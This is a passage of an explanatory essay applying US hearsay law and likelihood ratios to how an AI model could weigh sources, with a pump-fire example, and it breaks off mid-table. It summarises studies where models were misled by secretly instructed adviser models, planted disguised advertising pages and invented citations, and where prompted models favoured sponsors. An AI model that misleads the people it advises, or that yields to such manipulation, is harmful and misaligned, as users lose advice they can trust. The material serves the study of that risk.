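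Four justices, led by Ginsburg, went further and would have excluded everything Harris said. The police had caught him with the drugs, so he had little to gain by denying it, and even his admissions may have been an attempt to shift the blame. Still, a remark can damage the speaker without looking like a confession. O'Connor's example is "I hid the gun in Joe's apartment", which becomes very damaging if it leads the police to the murder weapon.

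The assistant should therefore divide the operator's letter into separate claims. "I ignored the alarm" is plainly against the operator's interest. "The pump had stopped" sounds neutral, but it makes ignoring the alarm serious, so it deserves much the same weight. If the operator added that the maintenance team had been skipping inspections for months, that claim would spread the blame, and appearing beside the admission wouldn't make it more credible.

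Ginsburg's point applies too. If investigators already suspected the operator of leaving a valve open, an ignored alarm might be the lesser offence. An operator in that position might falsely blame the pump with probability 0.15, which would cut the likelihood ratio from 30 to 2.

In criminal cases, a statement that exposes its speaker to prosecution also needs "corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate its trustworthiness". Otherwise a defendant's friend could try to clear him by confessing from a country that won't extradite the friend. The older version of the rule, reproduced by Lewis & Clark Law School, didn't specify which circumstances a judge should consider, and some judges looked only at how the speaker came to make the statement. The American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024* (2024) explains that judges must now also consider any other evidence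 that supports or undermines the statement.

Corroboration doesn't necessarily make an accusation safe to rely on. In *Lilly v. Virginia* (1999), as summarised in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*, a man gave a confession that implicated himself and named his brother as the killer. Virginia's highest court relied on the confession because the man knew he was implicating himself and other evidence supported him. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision because the brother, who was the defendant, had a constitutional right to confront his accuser.

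An assistant should consider the supporting evidence, as the 2024 amendment requires, but count it only once. If it raises the letter's likelihood ratio because the maintenance log agrees with the letter, and then multiplies by the log's own ratio, it has counted the log twice. It is safer to judge the letter by how the operator came to write it and apply the log's ratio separately.

### What the other side said

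Lawyers can also use an opposing party's own statements against that party. Rule 801(d)(2) classifies these as "not hearsay", whether or not they damaged the speaker at the time. The reason is fairness between adversaries, since a party has little reason to complain that it couldn't cross-examine itself, and it can explain in court what it meant.

The rule also covers what employees say about their work while they still have the job. People suing the company could therefore use the operator's letter even if the operator was available to testify and had nothing to lose by writing it. They could also use the press statement, but the company couldn't rely on this rule to offer it in its own favour. Another December 2024 amendment applies the principle to successors. If a worker dies and the family takes over the worker's claim, the company can use the worker's statements against the family.

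None of this makes the statements more reliable. Lawyers traditionally call them all "admissions", even when a company is boasting about its safety record rather than confessing to a fault. A model may have learned from legal writing that courts readily accept admissions, so it should check whether the speaker conceded anything before giving the statement extra weight.

### No time to lie, or no reason to

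Some exceptions rest on the idea that the speaker had no opportunity to make something up. Rule 803(1) covers present sense impressions, in which people describe an event while they perceive it or immediately afterwards. Rule 803(2) covers excited utterances, which people make while under the stress of a startling event. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Lundy*, a woman told a police officer that Lundy had returned with a gun. The court admitted her statement because people who haven't had time to reflect on an event are less likely to lie about it.

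Posner, in *United States v. Darnell Boyce* (2014), thought this was bad psychology. He cited research finding that people can invent a lie in less than a second and that spontaneous lies are more common than planned ones. Courts had also treated statements made 10, 16 and 23 minutes after an event as immediate. On excitement, he quoted a 1928 article by Robert Hutchins and Donald Slesinger: "One need not be a psychologist to distrust an observation made under emotional stress." Stress can make people worse observers even if it makes them more sincere.

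Suppose the engineer's 0.1 rate of false reports is made up of 0.06 from lies and 0.04 from mistakes. If panic cut the lies to 0.01 but tripled the mistakes to 0.12, the total would rise to 0.13. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 8 to about 6, so the engineer's report would be weaker evidence even though the engineer would be less likely to lie.

Afzali replied to Posner in *Letting Sleeping Dogmas Lie* and concluded that the two exceptions need no change. Posner's point about quick lies doesn't affect at least one good reason to value prompt statements, which is that the speaker has had little time to forget. An engineer who posts about the pump while the plant is still burning also can't have been influenced by the next day's newspapers.

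In Posner's own case, a woman named Portis told an emergency operator that Boyce had a gun. She took it back after Boyce wrote to her from prison, asking her to lie and explaining what to say. Her call deserved more weight than her retraction because she made it before he pressured her, even if her excitement did not make it more reliable. An assistant should therefore check whether a statement came before or after the speaker had a reason to change the story.

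Rule 803(4) admits what patients say for medical diagnosis or treatment, since a patient who misleads a doctor may get the wrong treatment. An injured worker who tells a doctor that he breathed fumes for an hour before the fire has good reason to be accurate. The exception would not usually cover his statement about who left the valve open, because that normally makes no difference to the treatment. The rule also covers some statements for which this reason is weaker. A patient who sees a doctor for a diagnosis just to support a lawsuit may gain by exaggerating.

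Dying declarations are harder to defend. In homicide prosecutions and civil cases, Rule 804(b)(2) admits what people say about the cause of their approaching death if they believe it is near. The operator's admission was credible because a false one could have led to the loss of a job or to prison, and neither threatens an operator who is dying. The exception relies instead on conscience, for the traditional reason that nobody would want to die having just told a lie. Conscience doesn't protect against confusion or poor eyesight, and it may not protect much against a grudge.

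### Do models adjust for motive?

Language models take a speaker's motives into account in simple cases. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, had models estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in an image. Each model then saw another player's estimate, either as deliberate advice or as an answer it had secretly observed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards secretly observed answers than towards advice, as people do, and they relied less on the other player when they were competing with that player.

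Next, the researchers described people who recommended a financial, property or medical option. They varied how close each speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker would earn from the recommendation. Their benchmark, which comes from *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025), assumes that a speaker tries to maximise

λ × the listener's benefit + (1 − λ) × the speaker's benefit,

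where λ is 1 for someone wholly unselfish and 0 for someone wholly selfish. A rational listener works backwards from the recommendation to what the option is probably worth. Wu and colleagues asked each model separately how trustworthy the speaker was and how attractive the payment was, then checked whether its opinion of the option varied as those answers implied. For GPT-4o, the correlation with the benchmark was 0.91. It was about 0.7 for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and only 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

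When the researchers used 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube, with the brand names removed, the correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19 across three models and several kinds of prompt. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the range to between 0.03 and 0.31. The models mostly did worse on long transcripts than on short ones.

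These low figures show that a model's rating of a product was only weakly related to its rating of the speaker's motives. They don't show that the models overrated the products, because nobody measured how good the products were. Every clip was also a paid advertisement, so the motives probably varied less than in the invented cases, which alone would lower the correlation. The models tested are also old now.

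Newer models still have trouble when a speaker hides a bad motive. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 24 tasks such as choosing among online listings that included a real scam. Another model, sometimes secretly instructed to mislead them, offered advice. Without advice, the models succeeded 67 to 74% of the time on average. Malicious advice lowered their success rate by about 41 percentage points, and honest advice raised it by about 20.

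The models could usually identify bad advice. When the researchers asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 to 1, the average was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for honest advice. As in the dog study, the models didn't properly use the information they had about the quality of the advice.

Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. Warning the models that the advice might be manipulative recovered about 18 points of the loss, and a more elaborate system recovered about 36. In that system, one copy of the model chooses an action without seeing the advice, and another rates the advised action without seeing the adviser's arguments. The system assumes that a rating of v has probability (1 + v)/2 if the adviser is helpful and (1 − v)/2 if the adviser is malicious. It then moves its estimate of whether the adviser is helpful only part of the way towards the Bayesian result.

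Both remedies also reduced the benefit of honest advice, by 16 to 17 points, and the formulas show why. The system starts with an even chance that the adviser is helpful, and one positive rating of v raises that estimate to 0.5 + v²/4. When the advice conflicts with the model's own choice, the system follows the advice only if this estimate exceeds the model's expected success rate. A model that is right 70% of the time would therefore need a rating of about 0.9 to follow the first piece of conflicting advice. That threshold is sensible in a marketplace full of scams but too strict when the adviser is a helpful colleague.

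Labels make a commercial motive easier to notice, though models may respond to them only a little. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) randomly attached tags to products in a simulated shop. For a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time, a "Sponsored" tag lowered that rate to 7.9–8.9%, depending on the model, while the platform's "Overall Pick" tag raised it to 19.9–42.6%. But many platforms earn a commission on what they sell, so they also have a commercial motive for their recommendations.

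A missing funding disclosure is weak evidence that a researcher is independent. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) found many cases in which academics with industry funding had not declared it. Undeclared funding can matter a good deal. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an analysis in which nutrition studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely as independent ones to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

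Advertisers can also disguise their pages as independent advice. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) planted such pages in search results. The thirteen models they tested recommended the promoted product at rates from 0 to 31.4%. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) proposes that AI search services warn users when the sources behind an answer contain affiliate links or sponsorship tags. An assistant could look for the same signs itself.

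The assistant may have its own interest to serve. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), twelve models whose prompts gently encouraged them to favour a sponsor recommended the sponsored option in 17 to 81% of trials. Most of this effect disappeared when the user briefly asked for a comparison, except for harmful financial products. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes models that advised a company whose chief executive stood to earn a bonus. Some openly cited the bonus as a business reason for their recommendation, although it was a reason for caution.

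### An admission made in order to be believed

Suppose an anonymous user joins the forum and writes, "I was on shift. I ignored the alarm, and the pump was dead for two hours." This looks like the operator's letter, but the writer may have bet that the company's share price will fall. Such a person would lose nothing by confessing falsely, and a confession is more persuasive than a bare accusation.

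Let q be the probability that the writer would post this whatever had happened to the pump. Otherwise, the writer behaves like the real operator. Then

P(admission, if the pump failed) = 0.3(1 − q) + q,

P(admission, if it did not) = 0.01(1 − q) + q.

| Chance that the writer would confess regardless | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the pump failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 15.4 | 0.79 |
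| 5% | 5.6 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 0.35 |

A one in a hundred chance that the speaker is a faker halves the likelihood ratio. The admission was strong evidence only because false admissions were so rare, so even a few fakers weaken it a lot.

An identifiable speaker can fake an admission too, by confessing to something small. The company might announce that it regrets its slow response to reporters and that all its equipment was working normally. In *Williamson*, O'Connor described mixing falsehood with self-damaging truth as one of the most effective ways to lie. The assistant can believe the company was slow to answer reporters and still give the company's denial about its equipment a likelihood ratio of 0.92.

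The operator's letter is more complicated because someone writing privately to a colleague may not expect to lose anything, which weakens the argument from interest. But the operator had little reason to perform for one colleague, so the letter is closer to the secretly observed answer in Wu and colleagues' dot experiment than to the deliberate advice.

Wu and colleagues varied what speakers stood to gain but not what they stood to lose, so their results don't show whether models give extra weight to real admissions or can recognise fake ones. Models do respond to citations, another sign of credibility, though a speaker risks nothing by offering one. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) had simulated users challenge seven models' answers, sometimes citing a publication that the models couldn't look up. The publication was real when the user was right and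 invented when the user was wrong. Compared with plain disagreement, the citations made five models more likely to give in and four worse at telling good corrections from bad ones. Telling the models to change their answers only on evidence they could check improved this judgment in just one of them.

The assistant should find out whether the poster would face consequences for the forum confession. If the poster gives a name that is on the plant's shift list, an impostor becomes less likely, though someone could have copied the name. If the named operator then repeats the admission to investigators, the assistant can treat it much like the letter. Until then, it should treat the post as an anonymous accusation, even though it is written in the first person.

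## Routine records and the standing of institutions

Two hours before the fire, a company technician wrote in the plant's maintenance log that the pump had stopped. The same company denied a failure in its press statement and in the accident report it paid its lawyers to write. An assistant that judged documents by the organisation behind them would have to trust all three equally. Courts treat them differently because the hearsay exception for routine records depends mainly on how and why someone made the record.

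### What makes a log worth trusting

Rule 803(6) in *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* sets the conditions for admitting a business record. Someone must have made the record at or near the time of the event, using information from a person with knowledge of it. The business must have kept the record in the course of a regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. The person in charge of the records, or another qualified witness, must confirm all this in court or by certificate. The judge can still exclude the record if the other side shows that its source or how it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

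The drafting committee gave its reasons in notes published with the rules (govinfo, 2013). Businesses check their records systematically and rely on them, employees have a duty to get them right, and regular record-keeping produces "habits of precision". These reasons cover most of the testimonial dangers. A technician who writes on the spot has no time to forget, and one who reads the same gauge every day is less likely to misread it. Colleagues would probably discover a lie quickly, because a false entry would send them to repair the wrong pump.

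Routine record-keeping does less to prevent unclear wording. Log entries are short, and "pump stopped" could mean the pump broke down or someone switched it off for cleaning. The assistant can check how the same log usually describes a planned stop.

Suppose the technician would write this entry with probability 0.9 if the pump had failed, and 0.01 if it had not. The 0.01 covers planned stops and mistakes such as naming the wrong pump. The likelihood ratio is 90, so the entry raises the probability of a failure from 0.2 to 0.96.

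Rule 803(7) also lets a party use a missing entry as evidence that something didn't happen, if the business regularly recorded things of that kind. If the log had no entry about the pump that afternoon, the likelihood ratio would be 0.1/0.99, or about a tenth, and the probability of a failure would fall from 0.2 to about 0.02. The lack of a report in a local newspaper would barely change that probability, because newspapers hardly ever report that a pump has stopped.

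Before admitting a routine record, common-law courts used to require everyone who had gathered, passed on or written down the information to testify or have a good excuse for not doing so. In 1927 a committee chaired by Morgan, who derived the testimonial dangers, proposed dropping this requirement, and Congress dropped it for the federal courts in 1936. The current rule also explicitly requires the opponent to show that a record is untrustworthy, which the 2013 wording did not. An assistant can likewise start by trusting a routine record, but it has no opponent to find problems, so it has to look for them itself.

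### Litigating, not railroading

The leading case on accident reports is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). It arose from an accident at a level crossing in Massachusetts on the night of 25 December 1940. Two days later, the train's driver made a statement at one of the railway's freight offices. An assistant superintendent of the railway and an official from the state's Public Utilities Commission interviewed him, though the official "took only a minor part", according to the appeal court's decision, *Hoffman v. Palmer*. The driver died before the trial. The railway's trustees offered his statement in their defence, and said they could prove that the railway took such statements as a regular part of its business.

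The Supreme Court agreed that the statement was inadmissible. The drafters' summary described it as "for use in litigating, not railroading". The railway may well have taken a statement after every accident, but a company can routinely prepare its defence. Routine makes a maintenance log more accurate because the people who use it need it to be right, whereas the railway needed the driver's statement to help it win the case.

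The appeal court had been blunter, calling the statement "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". Judge Clark replied in dissent that there was "hardly a grocer's account book" that one couldn't exclude on that ground. This is a good objection, since a grocer would like his customers to owe him more than they do, and the drafters agreed that courts had not traditionally excluded records for being self-serving. But to run his shop, a grocer also needs to know what his customers really owe him. An assistant should therefore ask whether anyone needed the record to be accurate for a purpose other than winning an argument.

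An accident report can pass that test. In *United States v. New York Foreign Trade Zone Operators, Inc.*, a seaman said he had slipped on ice at the edge of a pier. The ship's chief steward wrote an official report the next day, as the law required. The drafters cite this as a case in which the judges were satisfied with the writer's motive, because the report had a purpose other than the lawsuit that followed.

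The lawyers' report on the plant fire does not qualify as a routine record, because the lawyers wrote it weeks later, had not been there, and were defending the company. Their finding of "no sign" of a pump failure also depends on where they looked. The assistant should give it about as little weight as the press office's denial, which had a likelihood ratio of 0.92. If the same lawyers had concluded that the pump did fail, the report would be strong evidence, for the same reason as the operator's admission. If they attached the plant's temperature readings, the assistant can treat those as routine records and ignore the lawyers' conclusion, though it should check whether they left any readings out.

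In *Johnson v. Lutz*, a New York case from 1930, the court held a police officer's report inadmissible because it relied on a bystander who, unlike the officer, had no duty to be accurate. The drafters explain that when the person who supplies the information isn't acting in the regular course of business, "an essential link is broken", however carefully someone else writes it down. Most courts have followed the decision, although Wigmore disagreed with it.

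Suppose the maintenance log also contained the entry "Delivery driver says no noise from pump 2." This would be good evidence that the driver said so, but it would be only as reliable as the driver about the pump itself. A model can easily lose this distinction when it summarises. If a police report records a bystander's claim that a car ran a red light, a model might write "According to a police report, the car ran a red light," which sounds as though the police established the fact. "A bystander told police that the car ran a red light" is hardly longer and makes clear that the claim depends on what the bystander saw.

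### Officials, price lists, textbooks and old paper

Rule 803(8) covers public records, including an office's account of its own activities, things its staff observed under a legal duty to report and, in civil cases, the findings of an official investigation. The drafters thought that officials would probably do their duty and would be unlikely to remember the details without the record. Both reasons fit a clerk who records rainfall better than an investigator who has to decide why something exploded. Courts had disagreed about whether to admit investigators' reports. In 1944 a federal appeals court rejected a state fire marshal's report on the cause of a gas explosion, and in 1950 another accepted a Bureau of Mines report on the cause of a gas tank explosion.

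The modern rule admits such findings by default, but its drafters suggested that judges consider how promptly the investigation took place, how skilled the official was, whether there was a hearing, and whether anyone had the kind of motive that troubled the courts in *Palmer*. The assistant can ask the same questions about any government report on the plant fire. It should also separate what the inspectors saw, such as the position of a valve, from what they concluded.

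Market prices, directories and similar lists are admissible under Rule 803(17) if the public or a profession generally relies on them. The compilers want people to keep relying on their lists, so they have a reason to be accurate. Popularity is evidence that a price list is reliable, because a trader who acts on a wrong price loses money and notices the error. It is much weaker evidence when readers seldom find out that a source has misled them.

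The argument for trusting textbooks and other learned works is that their authors write for fellow professionals, who will expose their mistakes and damage their reputations. The drafters thought this might be sound, but they worried that jurors would misunderstand the books. Rule 803(18) therefore requires an expert witness to be there to explain the passage, and a lawyer can read it aloud but can't give the jurors the book as an exhibit. A model could also misunderstand a reliable source. A manual might say that pumps of this type usually run for ten years without trouble, but that wouldn't show that this pump was running on the day of the fire.

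Until 2017, Rule 803(16) also admitted statements in any authentic document at least twenty years old. Age gives some protection, because someone who wrote in 1950 can't have been taking sides in a dispute that began in 1980. But it doesn't make the writer any more likely to have seen events accurately or described them clearly. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules called the reasoning behind the exception questionable in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2016), since a document "does not magically become reliable enough" on a particular day.

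According to The Sedona Conference, a legal research group, the law professor Daniel Capra found fewer than a hundred reported cases in which courts had admitted documents under the ancient documents exception. But web pages from the late 1990s would soon be twenty years old, which was old enough to qualify. Capra (2015), in *Electronically Stored Information and the Ancient Documents Exception to the Hearsay Rule*, gave the example of a page from the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, dated 20 January 1998. An article in the UCLA Law Review, *Amending the Ancient Documents Hearsay Exception*, described the danger as a "theoretical possibility". The committee first proposed to abolish the exception, but the final amendment kept it for documents prepared before 1 January 1998, so it does not cover the tabloid's page.

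The committee's note in U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* explains that nobody had to show that an old document was reliable, so the exception could have let in vast amounts of unreliable electronic text. The committee added that old documents are not unreliable as a class. Parties can still use newer documents if they show that the documents are trustworthy, for example because the writer had no lawsuit in mind and wrote soon after the events. The exception depends on when someone recorded the information, so a letter from 1995 still qualifies after someone scans it, but a sentence added in 2005 does not.

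An assistant needs the same caution with a web page that carries an old date, because someone may have edited the page since. More generally, a loose test can work while few documents pass it and fail once millions do. Looking for a date, an author's name or a list of references is a loose test for web pages, since anyone can add these without checking the facts.

All these exceptions but the one for old documents are justified by a process, such as daily use, a legal duty or criticism from other experts. An institution's name is useful mainly as a clue to the process behind a particular document, though sometimes it is the only clue. An assistant that retrieves a news article can't see whether an editor checked it, so it has to rely on what it knows about the outlet.

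### How models respond to the names of news outlets

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark they call Learn2Discern to test whether models do this well. They first asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. Then they told it that a news outlet had given a certain answer, and asked again. The outlet's answer was the true one multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 outlets had three levels of popularity, with equal numbers of more and less reliable outlets at each level. The reliability scores combined several existing sets of ratings.

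If models judged outlets well, they would change their answers more when a reliable outlet disagreed with them than when an unreliable one did. In nearly 670,000 trials on thirteen models, the size of the change had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect match in rank order. For each model, the table gives the correlation of the size of the change with the outlet's reliability and with how much closer to the truth the outlet's answer was than the model's own. The last column shows how often a model that was right at first kept its answer when an outlet contradicted it.

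| Model | Correlation with reliability | Correlation with improvement | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.043 | −0.07 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.04 | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.030 | 0.00 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.036 | 0.05 | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
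| GPT-5 mini | 0.032 | 0.13 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.034 | 0.05 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.029 | 0.16 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.019 | −0.01 | 54% |

Newer models were better than older ones from the same developer at recognising helpful answers and keeping right ones, and larger models usually were too. But sensitivity to reliability did not rise steadily with size or newness. GPT-4o was twice as sensitive as GPT-4o mini, but GPT-5 fell back almost to the mini's level. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model detect an implausible number but not identify which outlets are careful.

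The correlations probably understate how much the models responded to an outlet's reliability. The researchers measured each change in the units of the question, so a question about millions of people produces much larger changes than one about percentages, whichever outlet it names. This adds a lot of noise when they pool the questions. Their other measure avoids the problem by comparing two outlets that gave the same answer to the same question. The more reliable outlet produced the larger change 51 to 52% of the time, where 50% is chance. But this measure counts a tie as half, and models left their answers unchanged in almost half of all trials. If half the pairs were ties, a score of 52% would mean that the more reliable outlet produced the larger change in 54% of the other pairs, which is still a very weak effect.

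How strong the effect should have been is less clear. A fringe website that invents stories about politicians may have no reason to misreport the ratio of pupils to teachers in Haiti. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that credibility can depend on the subject, but they had no ratings by subject. Most of the 299 American users of AI chatbots they surveyed agreed that a model should change its answer more for a more reliable source. This shows what users want, but not how big the difference should be.

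The greater sensitivity to popularity is harder to defend, because in this test popular outlets were no more likely to be right. The researchers suspect models have learned to use popularity as a substitute for trustworthiness. Models may also have been trained on more text about popular outlets, leaving them less certain about obscure ones.

To find out what goes wrong, the researchers had models rate each outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again. These ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the reference scores, so the models had some information about the outlets' reliability. When the models rated outlets first, the correlation between the changes in their answers and the reference scores rose to 0.089, and the correlation between those changes and their own ratings was 0.46.

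Even an ideal model would score below 1, because a model that already agrees with an outlet has nothing to change, however much it trusts the outlet. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore apply too strict a standard when they conclude from the score of 0.46 that models also fail to apply the ratings they give. The prompt also told models to "update significantly" for highly reliable sources, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the rating and how much from this instruction. Still, asking for a rating first helped, and it takes little extra work. A more elaborate prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating also made models more sensitive to reliability, but they then abandoned too many right answers.

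One possible excuse for the models is that the test itself looks like hearsay. A user claims that an outlet said something, and a model might reasonably doubt the user. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked this with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini. In one version, the prompt stated that the model had searched the web and verified that the outlet gave this answer. In another, it presented the answer as a search result. The correlations with reliability ranged from 0.002 to 0.037, and none was distinguishable from the original result or from zero. With 2,000 questions per model, the check could have missed a small improvement but not a large one. (The prompt verified only that the outlet had made the claim, so a model still had every reason to consider how reliable the outlet was.)

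GPT-5, the newest model in this test, came out in August 2025, and later models may judge outlets better. Taken together, GPT-5.4 and the other models in Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment deferred more to a supposed expert than to a majority. The next section describes models' preferences among governments, newspapers and private individuals.

### When the bad source is the only one

Models do better when they can compare a good source with a bad one. *The SMeL Test*, from August 2025, used invented government agencies, crimes and disasters so models couldn't already know the answers. The researchers had GPT-4o write documents in the style of seven kinds of source, from the Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy theories. They labelled each document with its supposed web address and told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

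There were three tasks. In the first, the model saw only an untrustworthy document that answered the question, and was supposed to say "I don't know". In the second, it had to choose between a good and a bad source that gave different numbers. In the third, it had to write a summary without using anything from the bad source. The table shows the error rates when the bad source was an anonymous, conspiratorial document and the good source, if there was one, was in the style of the *New York Times*.

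| Model | Repeated the bad source when it was alone | Failed to give the good source's number | Used the bad source in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 43.0% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 16.8% | 33.3% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 5.7% | 31.3% |
| o3 | 100% | 4.7% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always preferred the newspaper to the conspiracy theorist, yet it repeated the conspiracy theorist's claims every time it had no other source. It could evidently rank the two, but a model also needs to judge whether the best source available is good enough. In the pump case, an assistant that finds only the forum post has to make that judgment.

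The test is stricter than real life, because it counts any answer as an error when the only source is unreliable. Most users would find "The only figure I found is in an anonymous document" more helpful than "I don't know". The researchers also tried pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and added a conflicting detail to each, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 24%, but most of those errors were "I don't know" answers, which it gave 22% of the time, and it rarely chose the wrong detail. When the researchers asked for an explanation, it usually recognised that the Reuters article was more trustworthy, though it had still declined to rely on it.

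Gemini sometimes failed to apply its own warnings in its summaries. In one case, its reasoning began with a warning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but the finished summary mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction.

### How far a good record carries

A reliable source is reliable about some things and not others. In a 1924 case that the federal drafters cite, *Daily v. Grand Lodge*, an Illinois court accepted a church's record as proof that a baptism had taken place, and where and when. It did not accept the record as proof of the child's age, except that the child must have been born by then. The priest had seen the baptism but not the birth. (Rule 803(11) has since relaxed this, because people are unlikely to give a priest false information on such an occasion.)

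An assistant can apply the same idea to a speaker's track record. Suppose an engineer has been right in eight of ten yes-or-no statements about pumps. A simple way to keep this short record from counting too much is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which gives an estimated accuracy of 9/12, or 0.75. If the engineer is equally likely to be wrong whether the true answer is yes or no, the engineer's next statement about a pump has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.25 = 3.

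For a statement about sprinklers, the assistant might count four statements about pumps as one about sprinklers. The record then becomes two right answers out of two and a half, and the estimate is 3/4.5, or 0.67, for a likelihood ratio of 2. If the engineer gives an opinion on the company's finances, the assistant may assign the pump record no weight, which leaves an estimate of 0.5 and a ratio of 1. The discount for a change of subject is a judgment, and the assistant should revise it as soon as it can check some statements about sprinklers.

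*Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, from November 2026, measured how far models extend a track record. In its invented village, two people, Oren and Teo, predicted each week whether the river would rise or fall to a certain level. Over twenty weeks, one was right eighteen times and the other ten, which is no better than chance. Six models then judged explanations the two gave for other local events. For example, one of them might blame a summer fever on the goat pens or on the spirits of a burial ground. The study recorded how many more points of belief, out of 100, a model gave a claim when it came from the better forecaster rather than the other.

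| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

All six models used the record for new forecasts, and all but Llama extended it to natural causes. None extended it much to spiritual ones. This may be partly because the models gave spiritual claims almost no chance of being true to begin with, so a good source could hardly make them more credible. A version that tested this had the model play a lifelong villager in a world where people take spirits to exist. The gap between natural and spiritual causes remained in Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, though it was small in DeepSeek, and it disappeared in Qwen.

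It seems sensible to ignore someone's forecasting record when they make claims about ghosts. Relying on that record for claims about fevers is more questionable, since someone can be excellent at forecasting a river and know nothing about disease. GPT-5 and DeepSeek both gave the better forecaster as much extra credit on natural causes as on the river itself, so they applied almost no discount for the change of subject.

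How the forecaster claimed to know affected the models' answers. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, the advantage on natural causes fell in every model, by roughly 5 to 18 points. The forecasts and results were identical, but a person who reads a marked post has a method that might work on other questions. Part of the drop may reflect a general discount for methods that nobody can check, because in Haiku and Qwen an "intuitive sense" of the river reduced the advantage about as much as the spirit did.

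Models can also mistake a speaker's vocabulary for knowledge of the subject. In another part of the study, they rated meaningless statements from either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had found the physicist more credible even when the statement used New Age language. The models mostly preferred the spiritual leader for those statements, but mostly preferred the physicist when the author replaced the New Age terms with words such as "entropy" and "decoherence", which left the statements just as meaningless. A model may therefore rate a press officer who writes fluently about impellers and discharge pressure as a good source on pumps, even if the officer has never been inside the pump room.

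## Reports of reports, copied reports and lost origins

The forum poster who blames the pump quotes an unnamed engineer, so the assistant is reading hearsay within hearsay. Until now we have assumed that the poster quoted the engineer correctly. The twenty news articles raise a different problem, because they may all repeat one story. In both cases the assistant has to work out how the claim reached it.

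### A ground for each link

In American law, Rule 805 of *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* allows hearsay within hearsay if "each part of the combined statements conforms with an exception". Suppose the technician had written in the maintenance log, "Operator shouting that pump 2 has stopped." The entry is the technician's statement, and the exception for business records covers it. The shout is the operator's statement and needs its own exception, perhaps the one for excited utterances. If both exceptions apply, a court can admit the entry to prove that the pump stopped.

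If the technician had written down a guess that a visitor made the next morning, no exception would cover the guess. The forum post has a problem at both links, because neither the anonymous poster nor the unnamed engineer spoke in circumstances that any listed exception covers.

Rule 805 sets no limit on how many times a statement can be retold. A statement that passed through five people is admissible if each retelling falls within an exception to the hearsay rule, even though each may have introduced an error. The rule determines admissibility, but an assistant also needs to judge how much weight a claim still deserves after several retellings.

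### What each retelling costs

The engineer says "it failed" with probability 0.8 if the pump failed before the fire and 0.1 if it did not. Hearing this directly raises the assistant's probability from 0.2 to 0.67. Now suppose the assistant hears it from the poster, who reverses the message 10% of the time. The poster can say "the engineer said it failed" because the engineer did say so and the poster got it right, or because the engineer said the opposite and the poster got it wrong:

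P(poster says "failed", if it did) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

P(poster says "failed", if it did not) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 4.1. A second relay does the same to these two numbers, and so on.

| Relays after the engineer | P(says "failed") if it did | P(says "failed") if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the pump failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
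| None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.67 |
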